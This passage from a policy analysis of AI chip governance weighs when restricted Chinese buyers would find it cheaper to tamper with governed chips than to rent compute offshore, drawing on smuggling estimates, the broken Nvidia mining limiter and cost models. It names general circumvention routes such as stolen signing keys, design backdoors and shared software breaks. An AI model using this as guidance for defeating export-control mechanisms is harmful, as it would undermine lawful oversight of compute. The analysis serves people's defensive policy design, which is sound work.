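*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rates the tamper resistance of cluster limits as medium and expects the remaining research to take less than a year. Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative and thinks only those imposed by outside equipment are achievable in the near term. Part of the disagreement is about where the limit sits. Network equipment is quicker to change than a chip, but easier for an owner to replace.

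An owner might also avoid having to break the limit by training in a way that needs less communication. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and one such project exchanged results only every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the leading models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that distributed training needs more chips in total, so a chip registry would make it harder to hide. A developer could avoid the registry only with untracked chips, which it would have to produce itself or smuggle on a large scale, and smuggling on that scale has already happened.

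A limit on cluster size applies to companies that rent chips as much as to those that own them. If the limit allowed groups of 256 chips, a company renting 2,304, as INF Tech does in Jakarta, would have nine separate groups with slow connections between them. It could serve users but would struggle to train one large model across all of them.

Workload reporting also works wherever the chip is located. To hide a job, an owner would have to falsify either the count of operations or the signature that authenticates it. The report would include tenants' jobs as well as the owner's, and a cap on job size would limit both. But the report would not identify the tenant, so a regulator would still need the host's customer records.

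Tenants already face a weaker form of reporting, because hosts can monitor power and network use. According to Ansari, software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the method on users who disguise their work.

| Mechanism | What an owner would have to defeat | Does an offshore renter meet it? | Readiness, according to Ansari |
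|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The chip's identity or the timing measurement | No obstacle; the chip passes honestly | Near-term in software |
| Renewable licence | The licence check, in firmware or across the chip | Only through the host, if the terms restrict users | Needs research to resist strong attackers |
| Cluster limit | The keys that decide which chips may connect | Yes; it caps the size of the tenant's cluster | Speculative on the chip; near-term in outside equipment |
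| Workload reporting | The operation count or its signature | Yes; it records the tenant's job, and a cap would stop it | Needs research |

Renting chips offshore fully substitutes for tampering only when the mechanism concerns where a chip is or who owns it. Renting gets a company around cluster and workload limits only if the host's chips lack the mechanism that enforces them. Almost all chips now in use lack it, and replacing them would take years.

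### The one-time cost

*F* includes researchers' salaries, laboratory time, chips ruined in experiments and the cost of failed attempts. It depends heavily on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes three tiers of attacker, and the last column of the table below describes each in terms of *F* and *v*.

| Attacker | Realistic means | Likely effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial company | Mostly flaws in firmware and licence software | Low *v* if one flaw works on every chip |
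| Well-funded non-state group | Physical attacks on selected chips | Higher *F*, plus skilled work on each chip |
| Nation-state | Specialised laboratories; interference with design or manufacture | Very high *F*; low *v* only if the weakness is built into every chip |

Large Chinese internet companies only partly fit the first tier, because their motive is commercial but their budgets are large. Petrie assumes a clandestine project with a budget of $1 billion and a goal of unlocking at least 10,000 chips. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia was to cost two and a half times that budget.

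Petrie's $1 billion describes an attacker that the design should withstand. It is not an estimate of *F*, but it indicates how much the number of chips matters. Spread over 10,000 chips, it comes to $100,000 a chip, more than an H100 costs in China, while over 100,000 chips it comes to $10,000 a chip.

The 2024 studies mostly explain why today's security features are not enough. RAND found that the H100's features protect cloud customers from one another but "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack" (quoted in Ansari). *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reached a similar conclusion about commercial chips generally.

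CNAS also distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Where inspectors can visit, permanent marks left by tampering may be enough of a deterrent, because an owner in Malaysia could lose its supply of chips if inspectors found them. The same marks would hardly deter the owner of a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, since no American inspector will see it. Only protection that stops a tampered chip from working would deter that owner.

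Tee and Happel note that researchers have repeatedly published attacks on confidential-computing hardware, and that Nvidia's version is not meant to withstand advanced attacks by someone who holds the chip.

Experts disagree about how far better engineering could raise *F*. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that on-chip mechanisms will have flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture, unless the industry makes a major effort that might include replacing millions of chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. One hardware-security expert interviewed for the work said researchers had broken every hardware security module (a device that guards cryptographic keys) they had obtained. This is one person's recollection, and Nvidia's AI chips don't contain these modules.

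Petrie argues that redundancy can reverse the attacker's usual advantage, because an attacker would have to get past thousands of blocks without damaging the chip. The argument is reasonable for physical attacks on one block at a time. It does not cover a mistake that every block shares, so Petrie recommends combining several different designs. The redundant design is also untested. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough once engineers added the protections that payment cards already have.

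An attacker may also have to pay *F* more than once. CNAS's proposed security module would refuse to run outdated firmware, so a manufacturer's patch could undo a software break. A flaw in the silicon would last until the next generation of chips, when the attacker would have to start again.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold millions of chips with a restriction that many owners wanted to remove. In February 2021 it introduced a limiter on its RTX 3060 graphics card to make it less attractive to people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The limiter detected mining and cut the card's rate from 40–45 million calculations a second to 20–25 million. Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented removal of the limiter, according to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*.

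Nvidia accidentally undid the first version of the limiter by releasing a driver without it, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). A second version followed on more cards that summer. By August the mining-software company NiceHash had recovered 70 per cent of full performance, and in May 2022 it announced a complete unlock for all but two of the limited models. Those two had a third version of the limiter, and NiceHash then recovered 90 per cent of their full performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

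The limiter therefore took 12 to 15 months to fail completely, depending on the starting point. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* gives the time as a year. But the limiter had lost much of its effect within about six months of the first launch, when miners could get 70 per cent of normal performance and so recover two-fifths of what it had taken away.

The delay still helped Nvidia. When the full unlock appeared, Ethereum was about to stop using this kind of mining, as TechSpot's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance* noted. The change came in September 2022, so miners had only about four months to profit from fully unlocked cards. A governance mechanism on an AI chip could likewise be useful if it held for most of the time the chip was among the best available.

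*F* and *v* can also fall on different people. In this case, NiceHash paid for the research, and each miner only had to install a program, so *v* was close to zero. But buying a break from someone else has its own risk. A few months before the real unlock, another tool that promised full performance turned out to be malware.

The case is only suggestive evidence about AI chips. The limiter was a commercial measure on a consumer product, and anyone could legally buy a card to experiment on. A licence check in hardened silicon should be harder to remove, but the reward for removing it would be much larger, because a single B300 server on China's grey market costs as much as thousands of gaming cards did.

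### Getting hold of the chips

Tampering with governed chips requires possession of them, which a cloud tenant never has. If the US government licensed governed chips for China, as CNAS suggested for some exports, a restricted company could buy them legally and tamper with them afterwards. Otherwise, the company would have to rely on smugglers.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 466,000 physical chips. About three-quarters of this computing power arrived in 2025, when many of the chips were Blackwells. The estimate excludes rented offshore compute.

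Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or left for China, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. After allowing for false allegations and assuming that only about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, its median estimate was 530,000. It then multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales and got about 700,000. Both results depend on guesses about hidden activity, so the final range is wide.

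Earlier estimates are smaller but still substantial. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap, although national trade figures often disagree for more ordinary reasons.

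Two allegations, both still unproven, account for most of the known cases. The Super Micro indictment covers servers with about 80,000 chips. Journalists compared Megaspeed's imports of at least 136,000 chips with the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia had counted at Megaspeed's sites.

According to Avellar and Grunewald, the Super Micro indictment also alleges that the defendants tried to conceal missing chips before an inspection by filling a site with non-working replica servers that had labels and serial numbers. A location check that needed a reply from a working chip would be harder to fool with a replica.

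Avellar and Grunewald also suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours. If 5 per cent of an owner's chips were missing, a request for 50 would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. Such checks would make governed chips more expensive to smuggle even if the chips were easy to break.

The smuggled chips had no strong governance mechanism, so these quantities aren't evidence that anyone has defeated one. They do suggest that a well-organised buyer could obtain enough governed chips to make a break worthwhile. Many grey-market orders are small, and one seller told the New York Times that companies usually ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A company with 300 chips could hardly afford to develop its own break, but a broker could spread *F* over all its customers, as NiceHash did.

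### The cost per chip

The per-chip cost has four parts:

*v* = acquisition premium + labour + failed chips + lost vendor support

For *n* chips, the cost-to-break is *F* + *n* × *v*, or *F* ÷ *n* + *v* for each chip.

The acquisition premium is the best documented. It is the difference between what a restricted buyer pays and what an ordinary customer pays for the same chip. Epoch AI collected prices from several cases and suggests resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. The last row below uses the December 2026 server prices given earlier.

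| Case | Ordinary price per chip | Grey-market price per chip | Premium per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips, 2024–25 | $25,000 | $51,500 | $26,500 |
| 4,800 chips, 2024–25 | $37,500 | $47,900 | $10,400 |
| 2,400 chips, 2024–25 | Not reported | $50,000 | Unknown |
| B300 servers, December 2026 | $96,000–150,000 | $412,000 | $262,000–316,000 |

The B300 premium is far outside Epoch AI's range. It reflects a new chip, a recent crackdown and one month's asking prices, so it may not last. It would also overstate the cost to a company that organised its own smuggling, because the price includes the brokers' profit. Epoch AI assumes that around 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through brokers, so companies may be smuggling some of the rest themselves.

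These are prices for chips that work on arrival. A buyer would pay less for a governed chip it still had to break, so the smuggler would bear some of the cost of tampering. The ownership costs calculated earlier from Chinese prices already include the premium, so adding it again would double-count it.

There is no public figure for labour. If a software break worked on every chip, a technician could apply it to a whole server in minutes. Physical work on each chip would take longer. If it took eight hours per chip at $100 an hour, 10,000 chips would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 people working for a year, but the labour would add only $800 to the cost of each chip.

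Ansari considers it economically implausible, even for a state, to alter thousands of chips one by one. The cost of labour alone doesn't justify that conclusion when a chip sells for $412,000, but a shortage of specialists and laboratory equipment or a high failure rate might.

An attacker that ruins some chips has to spread their cost over the ones that survive. If a share *q* of attempts fail and each chip costs *P*, the extra cost per working chip is *P* × *q* ÷ (1 − *q*), ignoring any scrap value. No one has published a value of *q* for AI chips, so the rates below are only examples.

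| Share of chips ruined | H100 at $64,000 | B300 at $412,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $650 | $4,200 |
| 10% | $7,100 | $45,800 |
| 50% | $64,000 | $412,000 |

Designers can deliberately make tampering more likely to fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a secure enclosure that destroys the chip if the enclosure is broken open. It rates the idea as moderately feasible, with an estimated timeline of one to five years.

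Redundant blocks can have an even stronger effect. In Petrie's design, an attacker has to disable most of the blocks, at least 5,001 on a chip with 10,000, without harming the circuits around them. If each alteration had a 99.9 per cent chance of doing no harm and the outcomes were independent, fewer than 1 per cent of chips would survive, and the attacker would ruin nearly 150 for each one that worked. At 99.99 per cent, about 61 per cent would survive. The cost per chip therefore depends heavily on the attacker's precision, which nobody can measure until such a chip exists.

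Losing vendor support means losing repairs, replacements and software updates. A study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year, according to Avellar and Grunewald. An owner that had to buy its own replacements at Chinese prices would spend about $290 a year for each H100 it ran. If B300s failed at the same rate, the cost would be about $1,850 a year for each chip.

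There is no public estimate of what missing software updates would cost. Smuggled chips already lack official support, so tampering with them would add little to this part of *v*. A company that had bought governed chips under licence would lose more, because the manufacturer could end support for all the company's chips after finding that a few had been tampered with.

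## When renting offshore beats tampering, and when it does not

Breaking a chip's governance mechanism pays only if the unlocked chips save more than the break costs. At the prices Chinese companies faced in autumn 2026, it would rarely have paid, because renting an H100 offshore cost about as much as owning one, and renting a Blackwell chip cost far less than owning one. This comparison does not apply to a company that cannot rent at all.

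### The break-even fleet

A company that runs its own governed chips saves *s* × *H* on each one, where *s* is the extra cost per chip-hour of renting offshore and *H* is the number of hours the chip works. Against that saving it must set *v*, the cost of tampering with each chip, and a share of *F*, the one-time cost of developing the break. With *N* chips, tampering is cheaper when

*F* ÷ *N* + *v* < *s* × *H*

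The smallest fleet for which a break pays is therefore

*N*\* = *F* ÷ (*s* × *H* − *v*)

The formula works only if *s* × *H* is greater than *v*. Otherwise the company loses money on every chip it unlocks, and a larger fleet increases the loss.

The illustrative cases below all assume that *F* is $50 million, *v* is $2,000 and *H* is 24,000 hours, or 91 per cent of three years. A *v* of $2,000 would cover eight hours of labour, three years of replacement chips and very few failed attempts on an H100, but no premium for smuggling.

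| Case | Gain per chip-hour | Gain per chip, before tampering costs | Smallest fleet worth unlocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting costs 50 cents more than owning | $0.50 | $12,000 | 5,000 |
| Renting costs 5 cents more than owning | $0.05 | $1,200 | None |
| Renting is closed | $3.00 | $72,000 | 714 |

When renting costs 50 cents more, each chip contributes $10,000 towards the cost of the break, so 5,000 chips cover it. When renting costs 5 cents more, no fleet is large enough to cover it, because even a company that got the finished break for free would spend $2,000 per chip to save $1,200.

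If the company cannot rent compute and has no other source, its alternative to tampering is to go without. At $3 for each lost chip-hour, the same break is worthwhile at 714 chips. To keep the threshold at 5,000 chips, *F* would have to rise sevenfold, to $350 million.

The $3 must be the value of an hour of computing minus the cost of owning and running the chip. Market rents are a poor guide to this net value. An H100 rented for close to $3 an hour in August 2026, according to Silicon Data figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), but a company that bought one at the Chinese price would pay $3.42 an hour to own and run it for three years. If the company valued the computing at only $3 an hour, it would not buy the chip, let alone tamper with it.

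A company that already holds governed chips has already paid for them, so if it can't resell them, it needs to cover only running costs of about $0.45 an hour. An hour of computing worth $3 then yields a gain of $2.55, and the threshold is about 845 chips. Closing the rental route therefore creates the strongest incentive to tamper for companies that already hold governed chips they can't use as they wish.

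### Adding the risk of interruption

A tenant can lose its lease, so *s* should include the expected cost of interruption. For the 60-day job priced earlier, a 10 per cent chance of losing access added 5 cents per chip-hour if the tenant kept daily copies of its model elsewhere and 22 cents if it didn't. Suppose a company runs such jobs back to back for three years, with the same risk each time.

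| Renting costs 5 cents more than owning, and | Full gain per chip-hour | Smallest fleet worth unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| The lease is secure | $0.05 | None |
| The tenant keeps daily copies | $0.10 | 125,000 |
| The tenant keeps no copies | $0.27 | About 11,200 |

A risk that costs a few cents an hour can therefore make a break worth developing for a very large buyer, even if it would otherwise never pay off. But keeping copies costs much less than developing a break, so most tenants would do that first to reduce the loss.

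Renting has other drawbacks that the hourly price doesn't reflect. Chinese developers hoping to rent Nvidia's Rubin chips would face limited allocations, queues and little freedom to customise the systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Its article *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* also cites a CNBC source who described a proposal that Moonshot pay 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese company. That could mean a larger deposit or a higher price. If it meant a higher price, renting a B300 would cost about $11.30 to $13 per useful hour, still well below the $19.81 it costs to own one bought on China's grey market.

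Tampering can be interrupted too. If the manufacturer fixed the flaw after 12,000 hours and the unlocked chips stopped working, a company that expected to save 50 cents an hour would need 12,500 chips instead of 5,000 to recover its costs.

### Replacing the assumptions with evidence

The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others at their values in the 50-cent case. The range for *s* comes from the earlier three-year price comparisons for the H100 and B300. For *v*, the low figure is the cost of replacement chips alone, and the high figure assumes the attacker ruins half the H100s it works on. The range for *F* is an assumption, and its upper end is the $1 billion budget of Petrie's hypothetical attacker.

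| Input | Range | Smallest fleet worth unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | −$11.15 to +$3.57 an hour | None, falling to about 600 |
| *F* | $5 million to $1 billion | 500 to 100,000 |
| *v* | $870 to $64,000 a chip | About 4,500, rising to none |
| *H* | 12,000 to 40,000 hours | 12,500, falling to about 2,800 |

The rental premium *s* matters most because it determines whether any threshold exists. *F* has an enormous range, but it only scales the threshold proportionally.

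The failure rate is the most important part of *v*. At a saving of 50 cents an hour, an attacker that ruined about one H100 in seven would lose money on each chip that survived. An attack that is cheap to develop but needs delicate work on every chip may therefore be less of a threat than an expensive software break.

A chip's useful life matters more than its row in the table suggests, because longer use also lowers the hourly cost of owning the chip. IFP finds that developers have used recent generations of chips to train leading models for roughly four years, or about 32,000 hours at the same utilisation. It expects that period to shorten now that Nvidia releases a new generation every year. A chip that is too old for frontier training can still run models for users, so the right value of *H* depends on what the chip is used for.

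Rents also change faster than anyone can redesign a chip. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. That 65-cent increase is larger than the saving assumed in the 50-cent case. For a company that had already bought its chips, it would have raised *s* by the full 65 cents.

At the prices Chinese companies actually faced, there is little reason to tamper with an H100. Compared with renting offshore, owning one saves nothing over three years and 94 cents an hour over five. If offshore rental were the only alternative, the five-year saving would make tampering worthwhile above about 1,400 chips. But a company in China could also lease ordinary H100s at home for five years at about $2.40 per useful hour, only 4 cents more than owning. Owning would then save $1,600 a chip over 40,000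 hours, which is less than the assumed cost of tampering, so tampering does not pay at any scale while such leases are available.

For the B300, whether tampering is worthwhile depends on how a company gets the governed chip. If it has to pay China's grey-market price, tampering is not worthwhile. If the US government licensed governed B300s for sale in China at US prices, owning would save $1.06 to $3.57 an hour per chip over renting, and a fleet of roughly 600 to 2,100 chips would justify spending $50 million to break the protection. Legal sales of governed chips to China would therefore create much of the need for strong protection.

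### A large internet company

ByteDance's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s in Malaysia indicates the scale on which the largest companies buy. ByteDance could not buy governed B200s at the price its host expected to pay. If it could have, owning them would have saved about $1.23 per chip per hour compared with renting, enough to justify spending up to $990 million on a break that unlocked all 36,000 chips.

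Companies of this size can afford to develop a break. Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan, or $7.6 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. A $350 million break would cost less than 5 per cent of that.

They also have more to lose if someone discovers the tampering. ByteDance has a large business outside China and relies on foreign suppliers. If it saw a 10 per cent chance that discovery would cost it $5 billion in lost business, the expected penalty of $500 million would raise the effective *F* from $50 million to $550 million. At a saving of 50 cents an hour, the threshold would be 55,000 chips, so ByteDance would not tamper with 36,000. If it could not rent and computing was worth $3 an hour, the threshold would be only about 7,900 chips, and ByteDance might tamper.

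So far, the large companies have turned mainly to Chinese chips. Tencent is considering moving up to half its budget for renting and buying Nvidia hardware to domestic suppliers, and would move most of it if it lost all access to Nvidia chips, according to sources cited by Reuters in The Straits Times. It had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. This is good evidence that domestic chips are their next choice after renting, but it doesn't show that they would reject tampering, because no strongly governed chip is on sale.

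### An AI start-up

A start-up with 2,304 chips, as many as INF Tech rents in Jakarta, would save about $23 million by tampering if renting cost 50 cents more per chip-hour than owning, which would not cover a $50 million development cost. If renting were unavailable and computing were worth $3 per chip-hour, the start-up could justify spending up to $161 million. Few start-ups have the money or specialists to develop a tampering method, so they would more likely buy one from someone else.

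Moonshot's behaviour suggests that a start-up looks for another host before it tries tampering. According to Tom's Hardware, the company has discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve its users. The talks followed the White House's accusation that Moonshot had used Blackwells in Thailand. Under the November rule, a European cluster of that size would need a licence.

While its larger competitors were renting in South-East Asia, DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Blackwells in China, according to a late-2025 report by The Information, relayed by The Decoder. People familiar with the matter, cited in Hindustan Times, say it has since been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If both accounts are right, DeepSeek has used two alternatives to offshore rental, neither of which required breaking a governance mechanism.

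### A blacklisted military institute

Some military users would refuse a foreign host at any price, and many hosts would refuse them. In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of prohibited weapons or military-intelligence uses. A foreign company that did such training could be added to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Hosts therefore had reason to turn away a military institute well before the November rule.

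But some military and state users do seek cloud access. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. He considers cloud compute sufficient for intelligence analysis but not for autonomous weapons, which need chips on site. An institute might therefore rent compute for some work and insist on its own chips for the rest.

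For work that cannot leave the building, *s* is irrelevant and the institute acts as if it could not rent. Its small fleet limits what it can spend on a break. With only 300 chips, it would have to value each chip-hour at about $7 more than the cost of owning and running the chip before a $50 million break paid for itself. An intelligence agency could well value an important job more highly than that. The institute is already blacklisted, so it would lose little if the United States discovered the tampering.

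### A state programme

A government with 100,000 governed chips could justify spending $7 billion on a break if it valued each lost chip-hour at $3, and it may value the computing for reasons unrelated to rent. Raising *F* from $50 million to $1 billion would add only $9,500 to its cost per chip. A high *v* would be a stronger deterrent. With Petrie's redundant blocks, ruined chips would add over $9 million to the cost of each working H100 if each alteration had a 99.9 per cent chance of leaving the chip intact. At 99.99 per cent, they would add only about $41,000, and a state that valued the computing at $3 an hour would go ahead.

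A state can also avoid tampering with chips one at a time. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design or manufacture the more serious danger, because it would affect an entire production run. Stealing a signing key would have a similar effect. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) warns that anyone with the regulator's private key could produce licences that chips would accept as genuine. The thief would then spend almost nothing per chip, however well the chips resisted physical attack.

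A state may not need governed chips. Beijing can direct Chinese accelerators to its own programmes and leave commercial companies to find substitutes. Tamper resistance would then slow the companies more than the state.

The table gives the figure that the break cost *F* must exceed to deter each of these actors, using the same illustrative *v* and *H*.

| Actor | Chips assumed | Renting costs 5 cents more | Renting costs 50 cents more | Renting closed |
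|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large internet company | 36,000 | Nothing | $360 million | $2.5 billion |
| AI start-up | 2,304 | Nothing | $23 million | $161 million |
| Military institute | 300 | Nothing, if it will rent | $3 million, if it will rent | $21 million |
| State programme | 100,000 | Nothing, if it will rent | $1 billion, if it will rent | $7 billion |

### Before and after the November 2026 rule

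Until 19 November, large Chinese companies could rent Blackwells in clusters of thousands, so offshore rental was their benchmark for other ways of getting new chips. Hosts now need licences to serve large Chinese tenants, which BIS may or may not grant.

A company that has to start developing a break before it knows whether the rental route will stay open can weigh both possibilities. In the next table, renting costs 5 cents more than owning if the route stays open, and each hour is worth $3 if it closes.

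| Chance that renting closes | Expected gain per chip-hour | Smallest fleet worth unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.05 | None |
| 10% | $0.35 | About 8,000 |
| 50% | $1.53 | About 1,450 |
| 100% | $3.00 | 714 |

Even a small chance that BIS will close off offshore renting could therefore make it worth developing a way to tamper with the chips as insurance. The incentive is weaker for a company that can wait for BIS to decide, because it would avoid spending the $50 million if renting stayed open.

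Estimates of how far the route will close vary widely. In ChinaTalk's model, uncertainty about the rule's reach accounts for about half the spread in results. That reach depends on which rentals the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves and how much computing gets through despite it. Chris McGuire, the former export-control official, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading of the recommender exemption could make it a very large loophole. WilmerHale notes that the rule also appears to expand BIS's authority. A successful legal challenge on that ground could reopen the route.

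### What replaces renting as the benchmark

If offshore rental were closed off, companies could still rent Huawei chips in China instead of tampering with governed ones. In September a provider in China offered a cluster of 158 servers with Huawei's 910C chips for 66,000 yuan per server a month, according to Shanghai Metals Market. If each server has eight chips, that is $1.72 per chip-hour. The 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's peak performance, so the price is roughly $2.26 per H100e-hour, the same as a one-year H100 lease in China. A company whose work runs well on Huawei chips would gain nothing by buying governed H100s and tampering with them.

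Peak performance overstates how useful the 910C is in practice, however. IFP reports that Huawei's chips are less reliable than American ones and that their software tends to malfunction, especially in large clusters. A company that lost a third of its useful hours to such problems would pay about $3.40 per H100e-hour, close to the hourly cost of owning an H100 over three years.

Supply is the greater difficulty. Tom's Hardware puts China's supply of domestic AI chips, one of the main substitutes for offshore rental, at up to 3.5 million in 2026, compared with demand of well over 5 million. Foreign factories make about a million of those chips, and the November rule restricts that production as well as offshore rental. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, according to a Financial Times report relayed by ChinaTalk.

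Smuggled chips without governance mechanisms are another alternative, and their price has risen steeply. An eight-chip B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and about $1 million some months later, compared with $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard. The Chinese price was $2.8 million by October 2026 and about $3.3 million by early December.

As long as ungoverned chips remain available, breaking a smuggled governed chip saves only the difference in price between the two. That difference might be small, since both have to get past the same customs officers. It would be large if China could buy governed B300s legally at US prices while offshore renting was closed off. At December's prices, each governed chip would then save its buyer about $293,000 to $354,000, including interest, compared with an ungoverned chip from the grey market. A $50 million break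 would pay for itself in fewer than 175 chips, and the cost of the break, *F*, would have to be about $1.5 billion or more to keep the threshold at 5,000 chips.

Those savings would not last if the break worked widely, because newly unlocked chips would increase supply and lower the grey-market price. The first users would gain the most.

### Using both routes and sharing a break

A large company may rent what it can and tamper to obtain the rest. Suppose it wants 36,000 chips, can rent 30,000 for 5 cents an hour more than owning them, and values each chip-hour it cannot rent at $3. Unlocking 6,000 governed chips would be worth $420 million before subtracting the cost of developing a way to do it, so the company would pay $50 million for that method. An analysis based on the average rental price or on the fleet as a whole would not show this incentive.

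Once it had paid for the break, the company would still keep renting its 30,000 chips, because unlocking a replacement for each would cost $2,000 and save only $1,200. If renting cost 50 cents more, the company would replace them as the leases ended and save $10,000 on each. A shortage of rental capacity can therefore give a company a reason to develop a break that it later uses on far more chips.

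Selling the tampering method has a similar effect. At a saving of 50 cents an hour, 17 buyers with 300 chips each would together pass the 5,000-chip threshold, although none could justify the project alone. If offshore renting were unavailable, three such buyers would be enough. A profit for the seller would raise both thresholds.

A shared software break or stolen key is especially dangerous because it brings *v* close to zero. If renting costs only 5 cents more than owning, a *v* of $2,000 prevents tampering at any scale, but with a *v* of zero, a $50 million break pays for itself across about 42,000 chips. That is less than a tenth of the physical chips Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China through 2025. Designers can limit sharing by requiring separate work on each chip. Petrie recommends that if a chip must store secrets, each block should have its own, so that extracting one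 does not unlock many.

### How much tamper resistance is worth buying

The effect of raising the cost of a break from $50 million to $350 million depends on the rental market. When renting costs 5 cents more than owning, the increase deters nobody, because nobody would have tampered anyway. When renting costs 50 cents more, the increase raises the threshold for tampering from 5,000 to 35,000 chips and deters the companies in between. When renting is unavailable, it raises the threshold from 714 to 5,000 chips, which stops most start-ups but not a buyer of ByteDance's size.

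Someone who expects offshore access to remain cheap and plentiful should therefore spend little on hardening chips against tampering by commercial buyers. Better checks on data-centre customers would do more to restrict the compute those companies use. Much more tamper-resistant chips make sense for someone who expects the November rule to hold, particularly if Washington also plans to sell governed chips to China. Ansari argues that circumvention should cost commercial attackers more than compliance does. That standard is easy to meet when a company can comply by renting, but much harder when complying means doing without the compute.

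The best way to spend on protection also depends on the size of the fleet. Adding $10,000 to the per-chip cost *v* has the same effect as adding $360 million to the development cost *F* for a company with 36,000 chips, but only $3 million for an institute with 300. Making every chip difficult to alter is therefore the better defence against large buyers and against brokers who sell one break to many customers. A high development cost does more to stop small users who cannot share it.

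Cheap measures are easier to justify, and IAPS estimates that software location checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, not counting changes to the chips. A demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, so a chipmaker might not need to build its own network. Such checks could be worth having even if a determined company could defeat them, because they make smuggling more expensive.

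Hardened silicon would take years to develop and deploy, while BIS changed the rental rules in a week. A designer starting in December 2026 therefore cannot know whether Chinese companies will be able to rent chips offshore in 2031. If the designer assumes they will and the route closes, the chips already sold will be too easy to tamper with, and a firmware update can fix only some of the weaknesses. Extra protection will deter few commercial buyers if the route stays open, but it will still protect against users who were never willing to rent.
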